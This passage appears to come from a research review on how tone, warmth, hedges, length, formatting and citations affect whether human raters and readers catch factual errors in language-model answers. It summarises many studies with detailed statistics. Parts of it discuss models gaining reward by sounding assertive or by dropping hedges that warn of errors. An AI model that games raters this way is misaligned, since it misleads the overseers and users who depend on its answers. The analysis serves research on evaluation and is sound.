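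The expert rates are also uncertain. They correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, and differences this large could easily arise by chance. But the main pattern would hold even if all three styles had the same true error rate. At the combined rate of 19.5%, the crowd could have caught at most 36% of errors in cautious answers, 22% in baseline answers and 11% in assertive ones.

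The experts, who were also the study's authors, acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Someone who expects assertive answers to contain errors may check those answers more closely. The models, which included Falcon 40B, Llama 2 13B and two Cohere models, date from 2023 and are far weaker than those in use today. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on such tasks, and those that remained might be harder to find, whatever the answer's tone.

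### Complex language and general impressions

Complex language, by contrast, did not visibly hide factual errors in this study. The crowd found them in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the experts found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowd therefore caught at most 20% of the factual errors in simple answers and 24% in complex ones, both close to the baseline. Complex language may have hidden repetition, which the experts found in 15.2% of complex answers and the crowd in only 3.2%.

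Raters' general impression of an answer did affect which errors they reported. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves. Raters rightly marked them down for relevance, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, which looks like a reverse halo effect.

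In that earlier part, the researchers also tested how much each kind of error affected overall quality scores. They fitted a regression that predicted one group's scores from the errors another group had flagged in the same 900 answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

The regression's low weight on factual errors may understate how much raters care about truth. The regression used errors that the crowd had flagged, and the later expert labels suggest that crowds miss most errors. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable labels make any effect look smaller. When raters checked for errors before scoring quality, their scores tracked the errors more closely. Some of the low weight may therefore come from raters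 not looking for errors, although the checklist may also have led them to think that errors should matter.

### Do raters like assertive answers?

In the same study, quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness ratings and 0.53 with complexity ratings. This suggests that raters like assertive answers, but an answer may also come across as assertive because it is good. The hidden instructions give somewhat better evidence of cause, because the researchers chose them. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious answers were also less useful, as the one about sloe gin shows.

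The researchers compared models to look for signs that training amplifies assertiveness. At a given level of quality, raters found Llama 2 more assertive than the other models and Cohere's larger Command model less assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without generating and scoring new answers during training. This is consistent with RLHF raising assertiveness more than quality, but the two models also differed in size, data and developer, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Command's results still suggest that a model can score well without sounding so assertive.

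### Changing only the wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to isolating the effect of tone. They took AI-written explanations of moral judgements, each about a picture and a short text, and planted errors in most of them. Some explanations left out a necessary step, some contradicted themselves and some mentioned a detail that was not in the picture or text. The researchers then varied how certain the explanations sounded, using "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in another. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or word fragments) on average.

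Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. So a confident tone made people report errors less often in the same content, although the effect was much smaller than the differences between Hosking's crowd and expert raters might suggest.

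These rates also seem to mix hits and false alarms, because they average about 46%, close to the average for all the explanations (48%) and well below the average for the flawed ones alone (58%). Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. These figures give a d' of about 0.7 for missing steps and 1.4 to 1.5 for the other two kinds of error. Raising the threshold for reporting an error by only about 0.2 standard deviations would then take the flag rate from the neutral to the confident level. As in the earlier study, people may simply have become slightly more trusting.

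Confident wording did not make participants agree more with the AI's verdict or report more trust in it. If raters behave the same way, a confident tone could make them miss errors even if they don't prefer answers for that tone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), however, found that confident answers moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position, but that highly assertive language was less likely to make them reverse their decision.

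Agreement with the verdict had a larger effect than tone. Park and colleagues found that 4% of participants reported an error in a sound explanation when it led to the verdict that the benchmark counted as correct, and 27% did when it led to the opposite verdict. Reports of real contradictions also rose, from 55% to 82%. People who disliked the conclusion were much readier to report errors, as the raters were with mismatched answers. Their suspicion was partly reasonable, since a wrong conclusion is some evidence of a flaw in the argument. The participants were judging moral reasoning, where there is often no agreed answer, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to dates and quotations.

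*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no link between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and how certain the model was internally (the correlation was 0.064). An assertive tone is therefore a poor reason for raters to flag fewer errors. Hosking's expert labels suggest that, if anything, raters should have been more suspicious of assertive answers, but the crowd flagged fewer errors in them.

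### Friendly answers

An answer can also make a good impression by being friendly, without claiming to be certain. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a warm chatbot makes people check less or believe more. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was correct half the time. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with a friendly line. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

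Participants agreed more often with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. The effect was 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.030), which would raise an even chance of accepting a wrong answer to 67%. The effect on correct answers was nearly as large, at 0.66 (p = 0.057), which would raise an even chance to 66%. The difference between these effects is far too small to show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. A shift in criterion would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. Consistent with this, warmth had no significant effect on the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

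Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked, either. Most participants did the same thing on all six questions, with 82 visiting ordinary web pages every time and 63 never doing so. So there is no sign that warmth worked by discouraging searches, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

The evidence that warmth affects agreement is modest. When the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Participants already found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.8 out of 7 against 5.7 for the warm one, so a colder comparison might have shown a larger effect. One answer in the key is also debatable. The researchers credit France with first recognising internet access as a basic human right, in 2009, but note that Estonia had given it a legal basis in 2000. Participants were also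 looking for answers for themselves, whereas a rater comparing a warm answer with a neutral one would see the contrast and might discount the enthusiasm or reward it.

Related studies disagree about whether a human-like manner makes information more convincing. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, people found information more credible when it came from a conversational agent than from static text, although they only watched or listened to what appeared to be someone else's conversation. *What's the Difference?* (2026) had 81 people diagnose medical cases with advice from an AI with either a human-like or a machine-like voice. The participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them, and the voice made no significant difference.

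Outside such experiments, a friendly tone may come with more errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five models on answers they had rewritten to be warmer with the same content. On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user's message stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. Retraining two of the models to be cold and direct caused little or no loss of accuracy and sometimes improved it, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. Instructing those two models to be warm, without retraining them, also raised errors, though less consistently. An instruction to sound assertive could also raise errors, which is another reason for experiments that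 hold the errors fixed and change only the wording.

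## What do hedges do to raters and readers?

A hedge such as "I think" or "I'm not sure, but" can prompt someone to check an answer, which helps if the answer is wrong. It can also make the answer seem worse, even if it is right. Most experiments on hedges study readers deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer, whereas paid raters compare two answers. If a rater votes against a hedged answer, training discourages the hedge, even though a reader who checked the answer might have been grateful for the warning.

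### A trivia game with hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for the capitals of obscure countries, so that participants would rarely know the answers. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

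Participants relied on both confident openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. They chose to look up the answer after about 90% of hedged openings. So readers seem to treat an answer without a hedge as confident, and adding "I'm certain" barely increases their reliance on it. But these participants saw only the opening words of each answer. Someone who can read the whole answer, or knows something about the subject, may pay less attention to a hedge.

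In the later versions, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds, saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

For the first group, Marvin was calibrated, so it worded every correct answer confidently and hedged every wrong one. Participants quickly learned this pattern. After 20 rounds they relied on 99% of confident answers and about 1% of hedged ones, and they made the right choice in 97% of all rounds.

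For the second group, Marvin was overconfident. It gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated after that. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. For the third group, Marvin was underconfident and hedged five correct answers in the early rounds. These participants did worse at first (66%) but recovered fully (98%). Needless hedges lowered accuracy only while they lasted, but confident errors made participants worse at using Marvin's wording even after the errors stopped.

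In the early rounds, participants accepted 81% of the overconfident Marvin's confident answers, though only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues call this relying too much on Marvin, but relying on a confident answer earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average and looking it up earned nothing, so someone with no other knowledge should have relied on every one. The poorer choices in later rounds are better evidence of harm. The scores may also overstate how well ordinary readers would do, since the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying.

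### Votes against hedged answers

To study raters, Zhou and colleagues examined four public preference datasets. Two came from OpenAI and contained web-assisted answers and summaries, one was Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and one was synthetic. The researchers had already catalogued 105 hedges and 76 confident phrases in models' answers, so they marked which texts in the datasets contained each kind of wording and compared the chosen texts with the rejected ones.

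| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain a confident phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedged and confident wording were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than confident ones.

These three pairwise results don't fit on a single scale. If hedged and confident texts both lose to plain ones by the same margin, they would have about equal Bradley-Terry scores, but hedged texts also lost to confident ones. Either the figures are noisy or the pairs came from different kinds of prompt.

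The overall bias against hedges is small. If the datasets contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 47% of the hedged texts were chosen, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. A small penalty could still matter in training, because a model can usually drop "I think" without losing anything that raters like. A reward model trained on these datasets also gave hedged openings lower scores.

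Raters might also have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on exam questions, answers with a hedge were correct 32% of the time and answers with a confident phrase 53% of the time. A rater who cared only about the truth would therefore reject hedged answers more often than confident ones. Some of the hedges may also express someone else's doubt rather than the model's. For example, a summary can contain "I think" because the person it summarises was unsure.

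Raters plausibly penalise hedges even when the answers are just as good, but this is unproven. A proper test would show raters the same answer with and without its hedge. In the closest experiment, by Park and colleagues, people reported errors slightly more often in hedged explanations than in neutral ones, but they did not choose between answers. Hosking's raters gave cautious answers low scores, which is weaker evidence because those answers were also less useful.

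### The same people in two languages

Both the game and Zhou's analysis of hedges dealt with English wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar game with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each language pair. Each participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening words of the answer.

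Participants relied on answers with strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 90% in the earlier game, so the rate depends on the participants and the phrases they see. Hedges had much the same effect in French and German as in English. In Japanese, people relied more on answers with any marker of certainty or doubt, including hedges. The same people were more cautious about hedges in English, so the difference probably comes from the language. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so "I think" may signal less doubt.

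Models partly follow these habits. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express how sure it was, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. The researchers still estimated a higher risk of people relying on a confident but wrong answer in Japanese (11.7%) than in English (7.5%). They calculated this by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong. The estimate is rough, because the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The study did not involve paid raters, but it gives a reason to expect that a penalty on hedges in English preference data might be smaller in Japanese data.

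### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In the calibrated version of the trivia game, every hedge marked an error. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared hedges placed by someone who knew the truth with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks one from a set that the person cannot see. The 210 participants read these exchanges from the person's side and said whether they would accept each choice or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to verify it. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

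One group read the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. For the other groups below, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and for two of these groups they also added hedges. The average acceptance rates give approximate values of d' and c if declining a wrong choice counts as a hit and declining a correct one counts as a false alarm.

| What participants read | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices | d' | c |
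|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Message with description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Participants were about equally ready to object with either set of hedges, since c was almost the same, but d' differed greatly. Well-placed hedges helped them reject the wrong choices, while the model's own hedges made them reject more of the correct ones.

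The researchers placed the first set of hedges on about half of the wrong choices and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 59% to 34%. They added the second set wherever the model's stated beliefs about which piece the person meant were spread widely enough. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong choices, barely better than chance, since about 64% of all choices were wrong. Acceptance of the hedged errors in this set fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Acceptance of the hedged correct choices fell from 87% to 49%, though the researchers did not test that drop separately.

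With about 42 people in each group, the study is too small to rule out an effect from the model's own hedges. The estimates suggest that people responded to them, but on correct choices as well as wrong ones. Better-placed hedges helped people tell correct choices from wrong ones, and the difference between the two sets of hedges was statistically significant.

Even when the hedges were well placed, participants accepted a third of the hedged errors. They didn't know that a hedge always meant an error, and unlike the trivia players, they received no feedback that could have taught them this.

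### Confidence labels beside a full answer

Developers could also display a model's confidence separately from its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong. One told the user to water a snake plant every day, another multiplied force by mass to find an acceleration, and the third gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. After at least 30 seconds, participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

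People gave correct answers an average score of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. The gap is about 0.16 standard deviations, so they could barely tell the two apart, even though the physics answer openly stated the wrong formula.

Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77. The effect did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect answers, which is consistent with a shift in criterion. The researchers assigned confidence levels regardless of correctness, so the levels could not help anyone tell right from wrong. The experiment therefore measures how far people follow a confidence display, but not how useful an accurate one would be.

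The effect is much smaller than in the trivia game, probably because participants could read the whole answer. They were also chatbot users rating a single answer. A paid rater who saw a high-confidence answer beside a low-confidence one might respond more strongly.

Readers may also disagree about what a confidence display means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer. Hedging words are no clearer than percentages. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. People also hedge to be polite, so a reader may mistake a real warning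 for politeness.

### How often models hedge when they are wrong

Hedges can help readers only if models use them more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to state their confidence.

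The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers and 88.9% of their correct ones without a hedge. For wrong answers, the share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Treating a hedge as a sign of an error gives a d' of about 0.5, so the hedges carried some information, though not much. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one.

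The missing details don't explain the lack of hedges, because the models hedged only 22.3% of their wrong answers even when the question was complete. The figures depend on the definition of a hedge, since the researchers put words such as "likely" and "generally" in a middle category that did not count as hedged. Their two raters agreed poorly on this coding at first and had to redo it. The researchers tested no proprietary models, so the figures may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

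In specialised subjects, hedges may carry no information about whether an answer is correct. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI physics and scanners, measured this with AUROC, roughly the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *MRI-Eval* reported a score of about 0.50 across 5,460 answers from four models, compared with 0.56 in Sadi's study.

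Asking models to hedge when unsure can sometimes make their wording a better guide to their errors. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short factual questions with and without this instruction. The instruction raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.62 to 0.82, but that of GPT-5 only from 0.50 to 0.53. The researchers also retrained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to match its wording to how consistently it answered the same question over several tries. On one set of questions, this raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73 without any instruction to hedge. Some models therefore have usable information about their own errors that they don't normally express.

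### When should a hedge count against an answer?

Even weak hedges can be worth following. About 44% of the answers in Sadi's study were wrong and about 17% were hedged. Under the scoring in Zhou's game, a reader who relied on every answer would earn about 11 points per 100 answers, while one who looked up the hedged answers and relied on the rest would earn about 16. If the same number of hedges had fallen at random, looking up the hedged answers would have reduced the score to about 9.5. This assumes that looking something up carries no penalty, as in the game, but following the hedges would still raise the score if each search deducted less than 0.28 points.

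Raters can reasonably penalise hedges that appear equally often on right and wrong answers, because these hedges make an answer longer and less clear without indicating whether it is likely to be wrong. Raters can also reasonably prefer a plain answer once they have confirmed that the claim is true. But a rater looking at one pair of answers can't tell whether a model's hedges are informative in general, because judging that requires many answers whose correctness is known.

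Penalising every hedge discards useful warnings when the hedges do track errors, and raters who miss errors are likely to do this. Suppose a rater takes 0.2 points off an answer for a hedge that seems needless, but adds 0.6 if the hedge warns of an error that the rater has noticed. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong and h the chance that the rater notices an error. Adding a hedge then changes the answer's average score by

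0.6qh − 0.2(1 − qh) = 0.8qh − 0.2.

The change is positive only if qh is above 0.25. If raters catch every error, a model gains by hedging any answer that is more than 25% likely to be wrong. If they catch 40% of errors, the answer must be more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. If they catch fewer than a quarter, the model never gains by hedging, even when an answer is certain to be wrong. The point values are invented, but such low detection rates are realistic, since the crowd workers in Hosking's study caught at most 21% of the factual errors in ordinary answers.

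This calculation assumes that hedges don't affect whether raters notice errors. If hedges prompt raters to check, they will recognise more of the hedges as justified, but they will also catch more errors and mark the answers down. A model that hedges its mistakes could then score worse than one that states the same mistakes plainly, because raters would have less reason to check the plain statements.

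## Do length, formatting and citations hide factual errors?

Raters tend to vote for longer answers and answers with more citations, but there is little evidence that either feature makes them miss errors they would otherwise catch. Many studies measured only which answers people liked or trusted. The clearest evidence that formatting can hide errors comes from coloured highlights. In one experiment, people caught 55% of wrong answers with highlights and 72% of the same answers without them. Other layout changes have helped people find mistakes.

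### Long answers with planted mistakes

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how much raters mind factual errors, bad English and brevity. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones, and others were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50.

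The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were obvious. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Raters saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or called a tie, so the experiment measured preference. Between them, 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, judged all 5,280 comparisons. Twenty "experts", all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Ratings start at 1000, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

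| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Three major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
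| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowd rated a 100-word answer with three major errors 55 points above a correct 50-word answer, which means the wrong answer would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. Some of the crowd may have clicked at random, which would pull every rating towards 1000 but can't explain why the longer wrong answer came out ahead. The experts rated the short correct answer 137 points above the longer wrong one.

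Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more favourably than brevity or bad grammar. The ratings only partly support this. Crowd raters clearly preferred answers with errors to short ones, but they rated answers with three major errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, which is within the margin of error. Experts ranked answers with three major errors far below both short and ungrammatical ones. Most other differences in the experts' ratings are too small to trust, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. GPT-4 penalised bad grammar more than the other judges did, and rated even answers with three major errors above ungrammatical ones.

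Every kind of error appeared in both long and short answers, so the design also allows a test of whether length hides errors. If it did, errors would lower scores less in long answers. Three major errors lowered the crowd's scores by 66 points in long answers and 33 in short ones, and the experts' scores by 270 and 197. Three minor errors lowered the crowd's scores by 59 and 18 points, and the experts' by 138 and 156. These results show no consistent sign that length hid errors. The crowd liked long answers and gave little weight to errors at either length.

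### Asking about accuracy alone

As a remedy, Wu and Aji had judges compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The accuracy comparisons come closer to measuring whether judges noticed errors, since a judge who saw a mistake but preferred the answer anyway could now say so.

Judging accuracy separately helped GPT-4. When it judged overall quality, it rated long answers with three minor errors above short correct ones (1206 against 1096). When it judged only accuracy, it reversed the order (993 against 1158). Crowd workers rated the long answers with minor errors above the short correct ones under both instructions, even when judging only accuracy (1036 against 963). They also rated short answers with three major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963). In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Wu and Aji report no significant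 improvement in the crowd workers' evaluations.

Length affected the crowd's accuracy ratings more than errors did. Correct long answers scored 93 points above correct short ones for accuracy, but only 20 points above long answers with three minor errors. This looks like a halo effect of length. The crowd had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice but did not have to look anything up, and adding a question to the form does not give raters the facts they lack.

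### Programmers and ChatGPT's mistakes

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) measured both how much people liked ChatGPT's answers and how often they missed the errors in them, using real errors instead of planted ones. The researchers gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The free version at the time ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Of ChatGPT's answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than the human answers.

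Twelve programmers then rated 56 pairs, each with a ChatGPT answer and a human one. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. With so few ratings, the margin of error on the 39% figure is at least 12 percentage points.

The twelve programmers missed errors even though they did some checking. All of them ran code from at least one answer, and seven looked up terms or concepts they didn't know. Seven attributed their misses to ChatGPT's thorough and readable explanations, and six to their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and overlooking errors, but with only twelve participants they could easily have missed one.

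The only evidence that style made the programmers miss errors is their own explanations, since nobody rewrote the answers in a plainer style for comparison. Wu's swapped-answer experiment also showed that people are poor at explaining their own choices. And the programmers chose the human answer 65% of the time and rated it more correct, concise and useful, so the style did not mislead them in general.

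Of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred, 77% were wrong. This would show that wrong answers were especially attractive only if fewer than 77% of all the ChatGPT answers the programmers saw were wrong. Otherwise, they may have picked correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

### Longer explanations and the ability to tell right from wrong

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured sensitivity by asking 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was correct. Some people saw the answer with only a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with a median length of about 9 words. Others also saw a short or long explanation. Depending on the model, the median length was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 words for long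 ones.

Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, length changed the criterion but not sensitivity. People's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations (d' of roughly 0.14) and 0.57 with bare statements (d' of roughly 0.25), where guessing scores 0.5. The statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two.

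However, participants in the experiment had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with, so it could not show much of a decline. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and the statements of confidence appeared whether or not the answer was right, which would have added noise. Even with the models' ordinary explanations, people in a related experiment scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. An expert who could normally spot a mistake might still miss it in a long answer, but this experiment could not detect that. It is also hard to treat the extra words as purely a matter of style, because a longer explanation contains more claims.

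Extra content can help people a lot when it is correct. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether factual claims were true with an explanation from ChatGPT, passages from a search, or no help.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

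A correct explanation from ChatGPT raised the share of claims people judged correctly by 26 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, so they don't seem to have singled those claims out for checking. On these figures, ChatGPT's explanations would help people more than the retrieved passages only if they were right more than about 70% of the time. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style, because an explanation argues for a verdict, while a retrieved passage may only supply the facts.

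### Highlights, steps and diagrams

Few experiments change only an answer's headings, bullet points or bold text and then count how many factual errors people catch. Much of the evidence on formatting comes from interviews. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 14 of 16 people using an AI assistant for help with software assumed it was correct because its answer was well formatted. One person kept trusting ChatGPT after it sent them to a nonexistent "Zigzag" menu option. These observations suggest that well-formatted instructions can win trust, but the study did not compare them with a badly formatted version.

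*HoT* (2025) tested highlighting more directly. Its highlights mark facts from a question wherever an answer uses them. The researchers collected 60 correct and 60 incorrect answers to maths and reading-comprehension questions, then made a copy of each without the highlights. Each of 63 students checked ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes for each. The averages give approximate values of d' and c.

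| | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Average time | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.2% | 21.2% | 62 seconds | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Highlighted | 54.8% | 15.5% | 47 seconds | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The students caught fewer errors in the highlighted answers, although the words were the same. The 17-point drop is about 2.6 standard errors, based on how much individual students varied, which is hard to attribute to chance. Most of the drop seems to reflect a change in criterion, meaning a greater willingness to accept answers, since the students also rejected slightly fewer correct ones. The fall in d', which measures how well they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, is small enough to be due to chance.

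The students also spent about a quarter less time on highlighted answers, so they may simply have checked less. A highlight can show that a number comes from the question, but not that the answer adds the numbers correctly. A reader who takes the highlights to mean that someone has checked the answer may not check the addition.

The students' gain on correct answers would outweigh their loss on wrong ones only if more than about 75% of answers were correct. The researchers estimate that highlights would raise overall accuracy on real datasets, where most answers are correct. But a rater whose job is to catch the wrong answers would do worse.

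Other layouts have made errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school maths problems. One group read the reasoning as ordinary text, while the others saw it as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a diagram. These three formats also included a summary of the problem and used matching colours for each quantity.

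| Layout | Judged correctly | Named the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who rejected all ten would have been right about 90% of them. Differences in the first column could therefore mean that students spotted more errors or just that they rejected more solutions. The second column is stronger evidence, because a student who was merely suspicious would rarely guess which of four to seven steps was wrong. The layouts probably helped students find errors, and did not slow them down.

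Both experiments used colour, with opposite results. One possible reason is that the students who had to name the faulty step could not rely on a general impression, while those in the highlighting experiment only had to accept or reject the answer. The successful layouts also put the problem beside the solution, and two of the three let students go through the reasoning one step at a time. Such formatting makes an answer easier to check, whereas a bold heading or a bullet point may only make it look organised.

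But more structure does not always help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats and planted an error in some of the solutions. In the plainest step-by-step format, people located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solution opened with a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. When it broke the problem into smaller questions, they located 90.5% of the errors but wrongly reported errors in 20.8% of the correct solutions.

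Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred the formats that helped them less, but the preference was slight. The plan format was the favourite of 13 people, and the plain steps were the favourite of 11. Each percentage is based on only about 25 judgements, so the difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance. The gap in locating errors is much larger and probably real, but the formats also differed in wording and detail because GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each one.

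### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation could help a rater catch an error by showing where to check the claim, but it could also make the rater feel that checking is unnecessary.

Citations seem to win an answer votes even when they are irrelevant. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by chatbots that search the web. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to see which were associated with winning. Longer answers and those with more citations won more often, though the effect of length was less than half as large when the user wanted to look up a fact.

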